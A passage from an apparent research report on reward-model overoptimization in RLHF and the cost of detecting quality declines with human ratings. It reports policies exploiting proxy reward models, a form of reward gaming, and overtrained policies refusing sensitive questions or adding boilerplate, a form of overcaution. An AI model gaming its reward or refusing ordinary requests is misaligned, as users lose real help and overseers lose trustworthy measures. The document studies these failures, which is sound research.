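3. Train a policy with PPO against the first reward model.
4. Score the policy's responses with both reward models throughout training.
5. Subtract from each model's scores its average on a shared set of responses, because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

The two models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's score was higher than the second's because the policy had learned to exploit features that only the first model rewarded.

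This test falls between a synthetic gold model and direct human evaluation, because people supply the labels but a network does the scoring. A gold model's scores are correct by definition, but both models here are imperfect copies of human judgment. The gap between their scores reveals mistakes that one model learned from its own 70,000 or so comparisons, but not mistakes found in both halves of the data. For example, crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. If both models learned that preference, a policy could fill its answers with false links without creating a gap. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such correlated failures make the test inconclusive.

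Bai and colleagues describe a divergence between the two reward models' scores, not a fall in the second model's score. The scores can diverge while both are rising, if the second rises more slowly than the first. The evidence for overoptimization in this test is therefore an inference from one reward model's disagreement with another.

The researchers ran the test with reward models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They concluded that larger reward models are more robust, which agrees with the gold-model results. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. Reward model size may not fully explain this, because each policy in those runs was the same size as its reward model. Nearly all the human comparisons were of responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so responses from small policies were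 unfamiliar to every reward model.

The gold-model results also suggest that reward model size has a smooth effect, but human data only partly support this. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for accuracy on their helpfulness comparisons. If its logarithms are natural, doubling the reward model's size adds about 0.5 percentage points and doubling the data adds about 1.0. Nakano and colleagues found 0.4 points for size and 1.8 for data, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had found 1.8 points for size on summaries. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the summarization comparisons, they found a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, which they say makes simple scaling predictions difficult. Human labels might therefore produce a jump where a gold model shows a smooth trend.

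### Crowdworkers' ratings during training

For their final models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, where a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so they could plot the reward model's prediction and the human result on the same axis. By then they had about 162,000 comparisons in total.

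The policies improved substantially with training, but the reward model's prediction was well above the human result. Bai and colleagues analyzed this gap and found that much of it came from something other than overoptimization, even though the gap might look like clear evidence of it when plotted.

The reward model based its prediction on single responses to conversations that other models had written, but in the human test the two competing models wrote every turn. When the researchers had the reward model score those conversations instead, its prediction was considerably closer to the human result. They also checked whether the size of the score differences was misleading, since differences may not add across comparisons. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the scores imply that A beats C 98% of the time, which may be too confident. Using only the reward model's choice in each pair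 made little difference. The remaining disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers on the same conversations is the part of the gap that overoptimization could explain.

Human ratings can fall below the proxy's prediction just because people's conversations with the system differ from the ones it was trained on. This difference can't arise in a gold-model experiment, because the proxy and gold models score the same responses.

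The reward model's own score rose roughly in proportion to d for much of training. Bai and colleagues guessed that this line might be an upper limit on the reward at each distance, and Aouad and colleagues have since proved that it is when quality is normally distributed. The KL penalty had little effect on these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a policy that had moved 100 nats lost only 0.1 units of reward.

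Crowdworkers also rated best-of-n responses with n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, chosen using an earlier reward model, and clearly preferred those from larger n. Human ratings showed no harm from best-of-n up to n = 64 in either WebGPT or this experiment, and neither project collected ratings for larger n.

### Declines that people did observe

The InstructGPT ratings are the closest human counterpart to the gold-model curves, because Gao and colleagues worked in the same setting. Labelers rated policies trained with different KL coefficients, and ratings were best around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 2, the strongest penalty, and 0, which is no penalty. The policy with no penalty did poorly even though the researchers had also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training, partly to protect the model's general abilities.

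This is a human-rated peak outside summarization, but it can't be used to fit Gao's formula because the horizontal axis is the penalty coefficient rather than the KL divergence, and each point is a separate training run. Unstable training could also have contributed to the low rating without a penalty. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, thought that even their coefficient of 0.001 might be unnecessary. Their reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, while InstructGPT's had at most 6 billion. The different findings may therefore be another sign that larger reward models tolerate more optimization, although the two projects differed in many other ways.

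Bai and colleagues saw a different failure at an earlier stage of their work. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any sensitive question, and would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. In the human comparisons, the policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. Because crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful response in these conversations, the data contained few examples of really good answers to harmful requests, and a refusal was enough to earn a high score. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts that asked for help.

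*Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, replaced human labels for harmlessness with judgments from a language model. It reports crowdworker Elo scores for snapshots of its training runs and describes over-trained models that gave harsh replies or added boilerplate reassurance. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), one policy was trained without human helpfulness data. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful as training continued, though it stayed reasonably competent for 250 steps. A second policy, whose reward model did include helpfulness data, became both more helpful and more harmless. Human ratings of the first policy's helpfulness fell within a single run, but its reward didn't measure helpfulness, so the decline is only weak evidence of how long a reward model that does measure it would stay reliable under optimization.

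### Fresh labels and the gain from retraining

Gao and colleagues predicted that k rounds of retraining would add βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming that distances add up and every round follows the same curve. The total is then k times the reward from a single round of length d/k, so it peaks at k times the single-round peak, at k times the distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round peaks at 1.36 standard deviations and five rounds would peak at 6.8. This gain is so large that the assumptions must fail somewhere.

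About once a week for five weeks, Bai and colleagues deployed their latest policies, collected new comparisons from crowdworkers and trained new reward models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but those policies had also benefited from more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two reward models, each trained on 44,000 comparisons. One model's comparisons all came from the original model's responses, while the other's were drawn equally from the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. At various snapshots during training, crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the more varied data.

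This supports the direction of the prediction, as did the preference for fresh labels that Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019. It does not test the size of the gain, because the experiment compared two sources of data rather than different numbers of rounds, and every new policy started from the same initial model, so distances did not add up from round to round. There are also signs that later rounds would gain less. The final reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between the original model's responses, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for the weekly policies' responses. Choices become harder to predict as the responses improve. In Gao's formula this would probably appear as a smaller α in each round, whereas the prediction holds α constant.

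The best measurement of overoptimization over several rounds, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), uses a gold model. It covers four rounds with a policy of about 410 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. In each round, the gold model labelled new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four under every design. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. This is a problem for the prediction, because adding up the distances requires each round to continue from the last.

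Researchers could test the prediction by having people rate the policy from each round. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports a similar comparison, in which people and GPT-4 compared a starting model with three successive versions of an assistant called Beaver, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Checking Gao's formula would also require the KL divergence covered in each round and a comparison run that covered the same total KL divergence without retraining.

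### Checkpoint ratings in 2025 and 2026

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 appear to include human ratings at several checkpoints or optimization strengths of one run, though company reports may contain some. Textbooks nevertheless present the decline in human-judged quality as settled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that quality "as measured by held-out evaluations or human judgment" eventually degrades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a schematic curve of "true preference" that rises and then falls, citing Gao and colleagues, who used a neural network as the judge in place of human raters. The same book advises developers to evaluate the final system with held-out human judgments.

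The human curves in Choi and colleagues (2026) come from ratings of existing texts, so they include no checkpoints. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trained a model to ask research questions, and annotators inspected 16 samples for each of 300 prompts to check whether reward scores matched question quality. This tests the reward model at a single, mild strength of optimization. *RePO* (2025) analysed overoptimization across a range of training settings, but used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores.

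*Autorubric* (2026) evaluated a reinforcement-learning run on 81 held-out prompts every five steps. A human study would need the same kind of series, but here an automatic grader produced the scores. The average score peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45, a decline that scoring only the last checkpoint would have missed. The run is probably not a case of overoptimization, because the score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. A policy that is exploiting its reward keeps earning more of it.

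## What a human-rated curve costs and how small a decline it can detect

Human-rated curves are rare mainly because detecting a difference in quality half as large takes four times as many judgments. Researchers can therefore show cheaply that extreme optimization ruins a policy, but finding where quality starts to fall costs far more.

### The sample size for comparing two win rates

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the study can detect with a chosen power, usually 80% or 90%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies both ideas to language model evaluations and gives a general formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs.

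Suppose raters compare each of two policies with the same reference model n times, and the true win rates are p₁ and p₂. A single comparison is a yes-or-no outcome with variance p(1 − p), so the measured difference between the win rates has the standard error

s = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96s from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when the policies are equally good. If the true difference is δ, the measured differences scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84s. The study has 80% power when that point sits on the threshold, so that δ − 0.84s = 1.96s, or δ = 2.80s. Substituting for s gives

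n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

Halving the difference quadruples the number of comparisons. For 90% power, the constant rises from 7.85 to 10.5.

### A worked example from published prices

In *AlpacaFarm*, a study of whether language models can stand in for human annotators, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a median of $21 an hour. Comparing a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, cost $242 per model, or about 30 cents a comparison. The 10,000 comparisons used for training cost $3,000, the same rate. At $21 an hour, 30 cents buys 51 seconds to read an instruction and two answers.

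Dubois and colleagues measured human win rates of 55.1% for a PPO policy and 50.7% for best-of-1024. With 805 comparisons, each rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two measurements are independent, the 4.4-point gap has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. A study of this size has a minimum detectable effect of about 7 points. It would detect a true gap of 3 points less than a quarter of the time.

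The next table applies the formula at 30 cents a comparison and 80% power, where the better policy wins 55% of its comparisons.

| Gap to detect | Comparisons per policy | Cost per policy | Cost of a ten-point curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | $120 | $1,200 |
| 7 points | 800 | $240 | $2,400 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | $470 | $4,700 |
| 3 points | 4,300 | $1,300 | $13,000 |
| 2 points | 9,700 | $2,900 | $29,000 |
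| 1 point | 39,000 | $11,700 | $117,000 |

These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, that one person rates each pair, and that the price stays at its 2023 level. Gao and colleagues drew a separate curve for each combination of proxy size and optimization method. A human version with eight sizes and two methods would have sixteen curves, and judging the policies well enough to tell 55% from 52% on all of them would cost about $200,000. Human labels for the 90,000 comparisons that trained the proxies would add only $27,000.

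Thirty cents is probably a low price for careful work. For *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) paid professional proofreaders $325 each to read 100 news articles and rank three summaries of each. That is $3.25 an article, and at that price the 4,300 judgments for a single point on a curve would cost about $14,000.

### What gap a curve study would need to find

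The best-of-n example from the start of this report, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, shows how large the decline in win rate might be. If raters always choose the better of two responses, and response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under every policy, a policy with an average gold reward of R beats the starting policy with probability Φ(R/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This win rate is 76% at n = 147, where gold reward peaks, about 75% at n = 1,024, and 68% at n = 60,000.

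Detecting the 8-point fall at n = 60,000 would take about 500 comparisons per policy, or $150. Detecting the 1-point fall at n = 1,024 would take roughly 25,000 per policy, or $7,500. Real raters sometimes choose the worse response, which shrinks both gaps and raises both costs. A modest budget would leave the curve poorly measured near its peak. The comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released have the same limit, with a minimum detectable effect of 11 points between their policies at 3.8 and 19 nats.

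Small samples can also create a peak where none exists. If ten policies were equally good and each had 805 comparisons, the highest measured win rate would on average be 2.7 points above the true one. A plot would show a peak with lower win rates on either side, unless the highest was at one end. Convincing evidence of a decline therefore requires either a drop much larger than the standard error or a second set of ratings for the policy that looked best.

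### How far apart real models usually are

Whether these sample sizes are a practical problem depends on how strongly people prefer one model to another. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured the strength of these preferences with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users write a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models. Lee kept the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, and also used human judgments of 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions.

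Lee's measure is the preference margin, the distance between a win rate and 50%. When raters compare two models directly, the number of judgments needed for 90% power is about

n = 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the margin. The next table gives the margins Lee found at three positions in each distribution, with the number of judgments they imply.

| Position among pairs | Arena margin | Judgments needed | MT-Bench margin | Judgments needed |
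|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 32.1 points | 26 | 28.5 points | 32 |
| Lowest quarter | 19.0 points | 73 | 18.7 points | 75 |
| Lowest tenth | 8.2 points | 395 | 4.7 points | 1,175 |

The median pair needs a few dozen judgments because many of the pairs contain models of very different quality. Lee also attributes the large margins to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. Neighbouring points on an optimization curve are the same model at two stages of optimization, so their margins probably resemble the lowest tenth. Six of the 34 Arena pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and their median margin of 7.2 points takes 506 judgments to detect. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few pairs. The 95% interval for Arena's lowest tenth runs from 5.7 points, which takes about 810 judgments, to 18.6 points, which takes 76.

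Lee also found close pairs in other kinds of data. Margins were 10 points or less in 14% of comparisons between image generators on Pick-a-Pic, a public set of image preferences, and in 41% of model pairs on BigCodeArena, where people could run the code before voting. These shares are rough because Lee included any comparison with at least ten decisive votes. With ten votes, the standard error of a win rate is 16 points, and two equally good models would show a margin above 10 points about a third of the time.

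Lee also proved a limit that applies to every statistical test. The evidence in each vote is the KL divergence between the true vote probabilities and a fair coin, which is roughly 2δ² nats for a margin δ. (KL divergence also measures how far a policy has moved, but here it applies to votes.) If the votes together carry K nats, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test must add up to at least ½e^(−K). For 5% false alarms and 10% misses, K must be at least 1.2 nats. At a 5-point margin, each vote carries 0.005 nats, so any test needs at least 240 votes, while the usual formula gives about 1,050.

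Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before committing a budget. A pilot of this size can identify a large margin but estimates a small one poorly. In Lee's example, 50 judgments give a win rate of 56% and an estimated requirement of 731 judgments. The standard error of that win rate is 7 points, so the true margin could be zero or as large as 20 points. At 20 points, about 70 judgments would be enough.

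Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. Lee discarded them, which leaves the most favourable case. Ties made up a median of 11% of votes across the well-sampled Arena pairs, but 21% among the pairs with margins of 10 points or less. At the 21% rate, collecting 731 decisive votes takes about 925 comparisons.

### The choice of prompts and questions

Lee argues that MT-Bench separates models more easily than Arena because its curated questions produce more consistent preferences. In samples of 50 judgments per pair, the median pair's win rate was 6.6 standard errors from 50% on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. Lee attributes the difference to variation between prompts, which was about 1.5 times higher on Arena.

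The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. The margins in the table above are no larger on MT-Bench than on Arena at any of the three positions. The variance figures are also not directly comparable, because almost every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, so noise in that vote counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which lets Lee separate vote noise from variation between questions. The two components add up to 0.102 for Arena and 0.081 for MT-Bench, a ratio of about 1.3.

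Curated prompts may still make a human-rated curve cheaper, but the curve then describes only those prompts. Lee warns that margins from a curated benchmark can be larger than in open-ended use, so a budget based on MT-Bench could be too small for a study of ordinary users' questions.

The question put to raters can matter more than the choice of prompts. Shaib and colleagues asked proofreaders to rank summaries by FlanT5-XXL, StableLM and GPT-4. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the proofreaders preferred StableLM's summary to GPT-4's only 21% of the time. When the question was which summary best captured the main details of the event, StableLM won 76% of the time. Overoptimization near the peak would not plausibly move a win rate by 55 points, so a human-rated curve has to use the same question at every point.

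### Fifty judgments or thousands

Shaib and colleagues concluded that about 50 examples are enough to pick the better of two summarization models, which seems to contradict Lee. They collected rankings for 100 articles from each of three news datasets, drew 1,000 random sets of 50 articles from each hundred, and found that the same model always won.

The two studies agree on large gaps. By Lee's formula, detecting the 29-point margin between GPT-4 and StableLM takes about 31 judgments. The test is less informative for small gaps because every set of 50 came from the same 100 articles. It therefore checked agreement with the result on those articles, which could itself be wrong. StableLM beat FlanT5-XXL by 54% to 46% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, but even if the three proofreaders' rankings counted as 300 independent judgments, that lead would be only 1.4 standard errors. Shaib and colleagues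 left open how many examples it takes to measure the strength of a preference, and a curve depends on measuring that strength.

Machine translation has a longer record of close comparisons. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022, *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*) studied 4,004 comparisons between pairs of translation systems from Microsoft's internal evaluations. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and each comparison had about 1,200 judgments. From these results, they estimated the minimum detectable effect as the difference above which at least 95% of comparisons were significant. For English-to-French systems it was 3.8 points, while the median difference between systems was 1.2 points. In nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, the typical difference was smaller than the evaluation could reliably detect.

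Wei and colleagues describe most of these comparisons as underpowered, although each had about three-quarters as many judgments as Dubois and colleagues collected for two policies. The numbers don't carry over directly, because translation scores and preference votes are different measures. But companies developing a mature product often compare a system with a slightly changed version of itself, and adjacent points on an optimization curve are also slightly different versions of one system.

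### Using the same prompts and a better reference

Having raters judge every policy on the same prompts can reduce the number of comparisons needed. An unusually easy or hard prompt then affects all the policies, and part of its effect cancels when researchers subtract one win rate from another. Miller gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two win rates' variances minus twice their covariance. If outcomes for two policies on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 4,300 comparisons in the worked example fall to about 3,000. Dubois and colleagues used the same 805 instructions for every model, so the gap between PPO and best-of-1024 may be clearer than it appears when the calculation assumes independence. Their published standard errors treat each model separately, so the correlation is unknown.

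Best-of-n curves allow a further saving, because researchers can build the larger samples by adding to the smaller ones. When n grows from 64 to 256, the response with the highest reward-model score stays the same one time in four. Raters don't need to judge it again, and the difference between the two sample sizes on that prompt is exactly zero.

The choice of reference response matters because win rates are least informative near 0% and 100%. Under the logistic formula that Stiennon and colleagues used for their reward model, the number of comparisons needed to detect a given difference in reward is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the win rate against the reference. If the policies beat the reference 90% of the time, the study needs 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would if they beat it half the time. At the 96% win rate that Ziegler and colleagues recorded on Reddit posts,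 it needs 6.5 times as many.

Researchers can also compare policies directly instead of against an outside reference. By the same formula, policies that win 55% and 52% against a common reference should split about 53% to 47% against each other. Detecting this 3-point difference directly takes about 2,200 judgments at 80% power, whereas measuring two separate win rates takes 8,600 in total. If the policy at the expected peak served as the reference for the other nine, a ten-point curve would cost about $5,900 instead of $13,000. However, two policies from one training run can write very similar responses, so raters may declare more ties or judge less consistently, and the margin could be smaller than the formula predicts.

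### Raters per item and the number of raters

Having several people judge each pair usually wastes money when prompts are plentiful. Suppose a policy wins each vote with a probability of 55% on every prompt. A majority of three votes favours it 57.5% of the time, which raises the margin from 5 points to 7.5. The study then needs 470 prompts rather than 1,050, but 1,410 votes rather than 1,050. If preferences also vary from prompt to prompt, the extra votes help even less, because they give no information about new prompts. Repeated ratings are useful for measuring how much raters disagree.

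The number of different raters matters because one person's judgments tend to resemble one another, which violates the cost table's assumption of independence. If r raters each make an equal share of the judgments, and the correlation between one rater's judgments is ρ, their judgments are equivalent to at most r/ρ independent ones, however many they make. Dubois and colleagues selected 16 annotators. Even a correlation of 0.01 would limit that group to the equivalent of 1,600 independent judgments, far short of the 4,300 in the worked example.

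Lee found negligible correlation within prompts, which is unsurprising when nearly every prompt has one vote. That result doesn't address correlation within raters, which limits the effective sample size. Hiring more raters raises that limit. Having each rater judge all the policies also helps, because a taste that shifts every policy's win rate by the same amount cancels when the policies are compared.

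### Where to put the points

Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward at a distance x past the peak is βx² below its maximum. Doubling the distance quadruples the loss and, for small losses, cuts the number of comparisons needed to detect the loss by a factor of about sixteen. A study that only asks whether quality declines should therefore compare the expected peak with a point well beyond it.

Locating the peak can also be cheap if the formula is right. In the earlier example, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. If the same ideal raters judged one policy at d = 1 and another at d = 3, with 805 comparisons each, the total cost would be $484. Solving for α and β from the two win rates would place the peak between about 3.3 and 4.8 nats with 95% confidence. Points on either side of the expected peak help locate it better than points at the peak, where the curve is flat and a small shift hardly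 changes the win rate.

The low price depends entirely on assuming the curve's shape is correct, and checking the shape takes more points and much smaller errors. Gold-model experiments could still save money in a human study by suggesting where to put the points.

Researchers can also stop collecting judgments early when the answer is clear. Checking the results repeatedly gives random noise several chances to look significant, so the significance threshold must be stricter. Wei and colleagues simulated a design with three checks that stops with a significant result if the p-value is below 0.0221 and without one if it is above 0.5. It needed an average of 990 judgments to match the power of 1,200, or 18% fewer. With three times the budget, the gain in efficiency was up to 27%. On an optimization curve, this design would save money on the policies far past the peak. But stopping early without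 a significant result makes the smallest differences harder to detect, so the region around the peak would tend to look flat.

### Combining human labels with a model judge

Dubois and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 comparisons at $12 for model judges and $300 for crowdworkers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off between a noisy estimate from a small set of human labels and a biased one from a large set of model labels. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of labels.

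1. The model judge compares a policy's responses with the reference on a large set of prompts.
2. People judge a random subset of the same comparisons.
3. Researchers take the judge's win rate on the large set and add the average difference between the human and model verdicts on the subset.

Suppose the judge gives a policy a 60% win rate on 10,000 comparisons. On a random 1,000 of them, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 55%. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 54%. The judge's errors cancel on average because the estimate adds them through the large set and subtracts them through the subset.

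The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, as long as the comparisons people label are a random sample of those the judge labelled. If researchers choose some comparisons more often than others, they must know each comparison's probability of being chosen and weight its human label by the inverse of that probability. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to platforms such as Arena, which choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes. It proves that, unless the judge is perfect, such a platform must keep some random sampling to draw valid conclusions. Better methods are needed, because in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard that the paper cites, the votes could not exclude any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

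How much money the method saves depends on how well the judge predicts individual human votes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as a judge on Arena-style comparisons and found that it agreed with people 68% of the time. If wins and losses are equally common and there are no ties, this is a correlation of 0.37. The simple correction above would then make the estimate noisier, because the difference between a human and a model verdict would have a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.25 for a human vote alone.

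Giving the judge's verdicts a weight below 1 solves this problem. Sargent and colleagues choose the weights from the data, and they proved that with large samples the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone. With the best weight and unlimited model labels, the variance falls by the square of the correlation, here 13%, which reduces the human comparisons needed per policy from 4,300 to about 3,750. At the 2023 prices, ten model labels for every human one would cost about $450 per policy and save about $160 in human labels, so the method would lose money until judges became cheaper or agreed with people more often.

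Sargent and colleagues report cost reductions of up to 53%, but these come from synthetic experiments, and their method partly works by favouring cheaper model comparisons. Wei and colleagues had found a similar limit with automatic translation metrics, because even a perfect metric can't predict how ratings vary from one rater to another. On one set of crowdworker ratings, a perfect metric would have given only the precision of 1.3 times as many labels, although the possible gain was much larger on a set of professional English-to-German ratings.

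For an optimization curve, the random subset has to include responses from every policy, with a separate correction for each, because the judge's bias may change as the policy learns to exploit its reward model. If the judge and the reward model overrate the same things, the judge's bias would grow with optimization. A curve corrected only for the bias measured on the starting policy could then keep rising after human ratings had begun to fall.

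## Testing simulated annotators against human labels

A simulated annotator is a language model that supplies preference labels in place of people. Researchers describe the task in a prompt and ask which response is better, so unlike a gold reward model, it needs no training on human comparisons. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, the source of the prices in the last section, to find out whether conclusions reached with simulated annotators hold for people. They ran the same training methods twice, once with simulated annotators supplying the labels and judging the results, and once with crowdworkers doing both.

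### How AlpacaFarm imitates crowdworkers

Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction following. They call the result SFT 10k, short for supervised fine-tuning. SFT 10k then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and annotators chose the better response in each pair.

The simulated pool has 13 annotators, built from five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts differ in format, worked examples and the number of pairs the model judges at once. One GPT-4 prompt calls for long responses and another for short ones. All 13 annotators sample at a high temperature, so an annotator can give different verdicts on the same question. The researchers shuffled the order of the two responses because simulated annotators tended to prefer whichever came first.

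The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. In practice, they replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which match the annotator's verdict half the time, so they only had to pay for the other half. They did not flip verdicts when the pool judged finished models. Random flips pull every win rate toward 50% without changing the expected order (a 60% win rate would become 55%), so they would only add noise to an evaluation.

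Dubois and colleagues chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried at which win rates fell under heavy optimization, as win rates did with human labels. The fall in AlpacaFarm is therefore partly a result of tuning, so it doesn't independently confirm that simulated annotators behave like people.

### Agreement on single comparisons

The researchers tested 34 candidate crowdworkers on 25 comparisons where most of the student authors had agreed, and kept the 16 who matched those answers more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one annotator whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time. This is reasonable quality control, but it also makes the human group slightly more like the simulated one.

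The simulated pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a crowdworker outside the three and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt.

A simulated annotator could agree with the human majority more often than another person does. Suppose every pair has a better response and each person independently picks it 74% of the time. The majority of three people is then right 83% of the time, and a fourth person agrees with that majority 66% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm. An annotator that always picked the better response would agree with the majority 83% of the time. On these assumptions, the simulated pool is about as good as one more crowdworker and far from perfect.

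Agreement rates also don't distinguish random errors from consistent ones. An annotator that errs at random and one with a consistent bias can both score 65%, but a reward model trained on thousands of labels will average out much of the random error and learn the bias. Dubois and colleagues estimated the consistent part by pooling votes. The majority of four simulated annotators differed from the majority of four people on 38% of pairs, compared with 35% for a single simulated verdict. If most of the disagreement were random, pooling should have reduced it. Under the assumptions above, two panels of four people would disagree on 28% of pairs.

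The simulated annotators shared some stylistic preferences with people. Crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for simulated annotators.

### The ranking of methods

Dubois and colleagues cared more about whether simulated and human labels would lead a developer to choose the same training method than about agreement on individual judgments. The next table gives each system's win rate against Davinci003 on the 805 test instructions, with standard errors of at most 1.8 points.

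| System | Win rate, simulated judges | Win rate, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n responses, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred response from each comparison. For these two methods, as well as for PPO and best-of-1024, the columns show results for different systems, one that learned from simulated labels and one that learned from crowdworkers' labels. The other six systems used no preference labels from AlpacaFarm, so only the judge changes between columns.

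The Spearman rank correlation measures how well the two orders match. It is 1 when they are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and D is the difference between a system's two ranks. Two pairs of neighbours in the table swap places between the two rankings, so ΣD² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/990 = 0.98, which Dubois and colleagues report as their main validation result. Among the six models they trained themselves, one pair swaps, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

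A wide spread of systems inflates a rank correlation, so both numbers are less impressive than they look. Any sensible judge would put GPT-4 first and the untuned LLaMA 7B last, and each such easy case increases n without adding to ΣD². Suppose a study compares four close methods along with three systems that are obviously better and three that are obviously worse. A judge that ranked the four close methods at random would give ΣD² = 10 on average, for a correlation of 0.94. A judge that put them in exactly the wrong order would still score 0.88. The correlation is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge ranks close methods, which is where developers need help.

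AlpacaFarm ranked its four preference-based methods (PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME) in the same order as the crowdworkers. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the simulator picks the right method. Dubois and colleagues also tried Quark and binary reward conditioning, but did not have people evaluate these two methods because both had done badly during development. The comparison therefore could not show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method.

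Simulated and human feedback can also give the same ranking of methods but different sizes of gains. With simulated labels and judges, binary FeedME left the starting model's win rate unchanged, but with crowdworkers it lowered the win rate by 6.4 points. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation and 1.4 with crowdworkers. PPO's gains were close, at 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with crowdworkers.

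### The two reversals

Crowdworkers preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k, a version fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations, but the simulated judges preferred SFT 52k. The disagreement may be noise, because the human gap is 3.6 points and the simulated gap is 2.5, each with a standard error of about 2.4 points if the measurements are independent.

Simulated judges and crowdworkers disagreed substantially about ChatGPT and PPO. The simulated judges put ChatGPT ahead by 14.6 points, while crowdworkers put PPO ahead by 2.2. Dubois and colleagues do not regard this as a major mistake, since nobody would expect a 7-billion-parameter model to be much better than ChatGPT. They attribute the human result to length. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged 333 characters, while those of the PPO policy averaged more than 600 near its peak. In a later evaluation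 with a slightly different simulated annotator, ChatGPT without the limit won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO policy won 44%.

Like humans, the simulated annotators preferred long answers, so length doesn't explain why they rated ChatGPT so much higher than humans did. Dubois and colleagues also found that simulated annotators favour responses from the model they run on. Four of the 13 ran on ChatGPT, which may account for part of the gap. This bias could distort any comparison in which one system runs on the same model as the annotator.

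### Policies trained on simulated labels and judged by people

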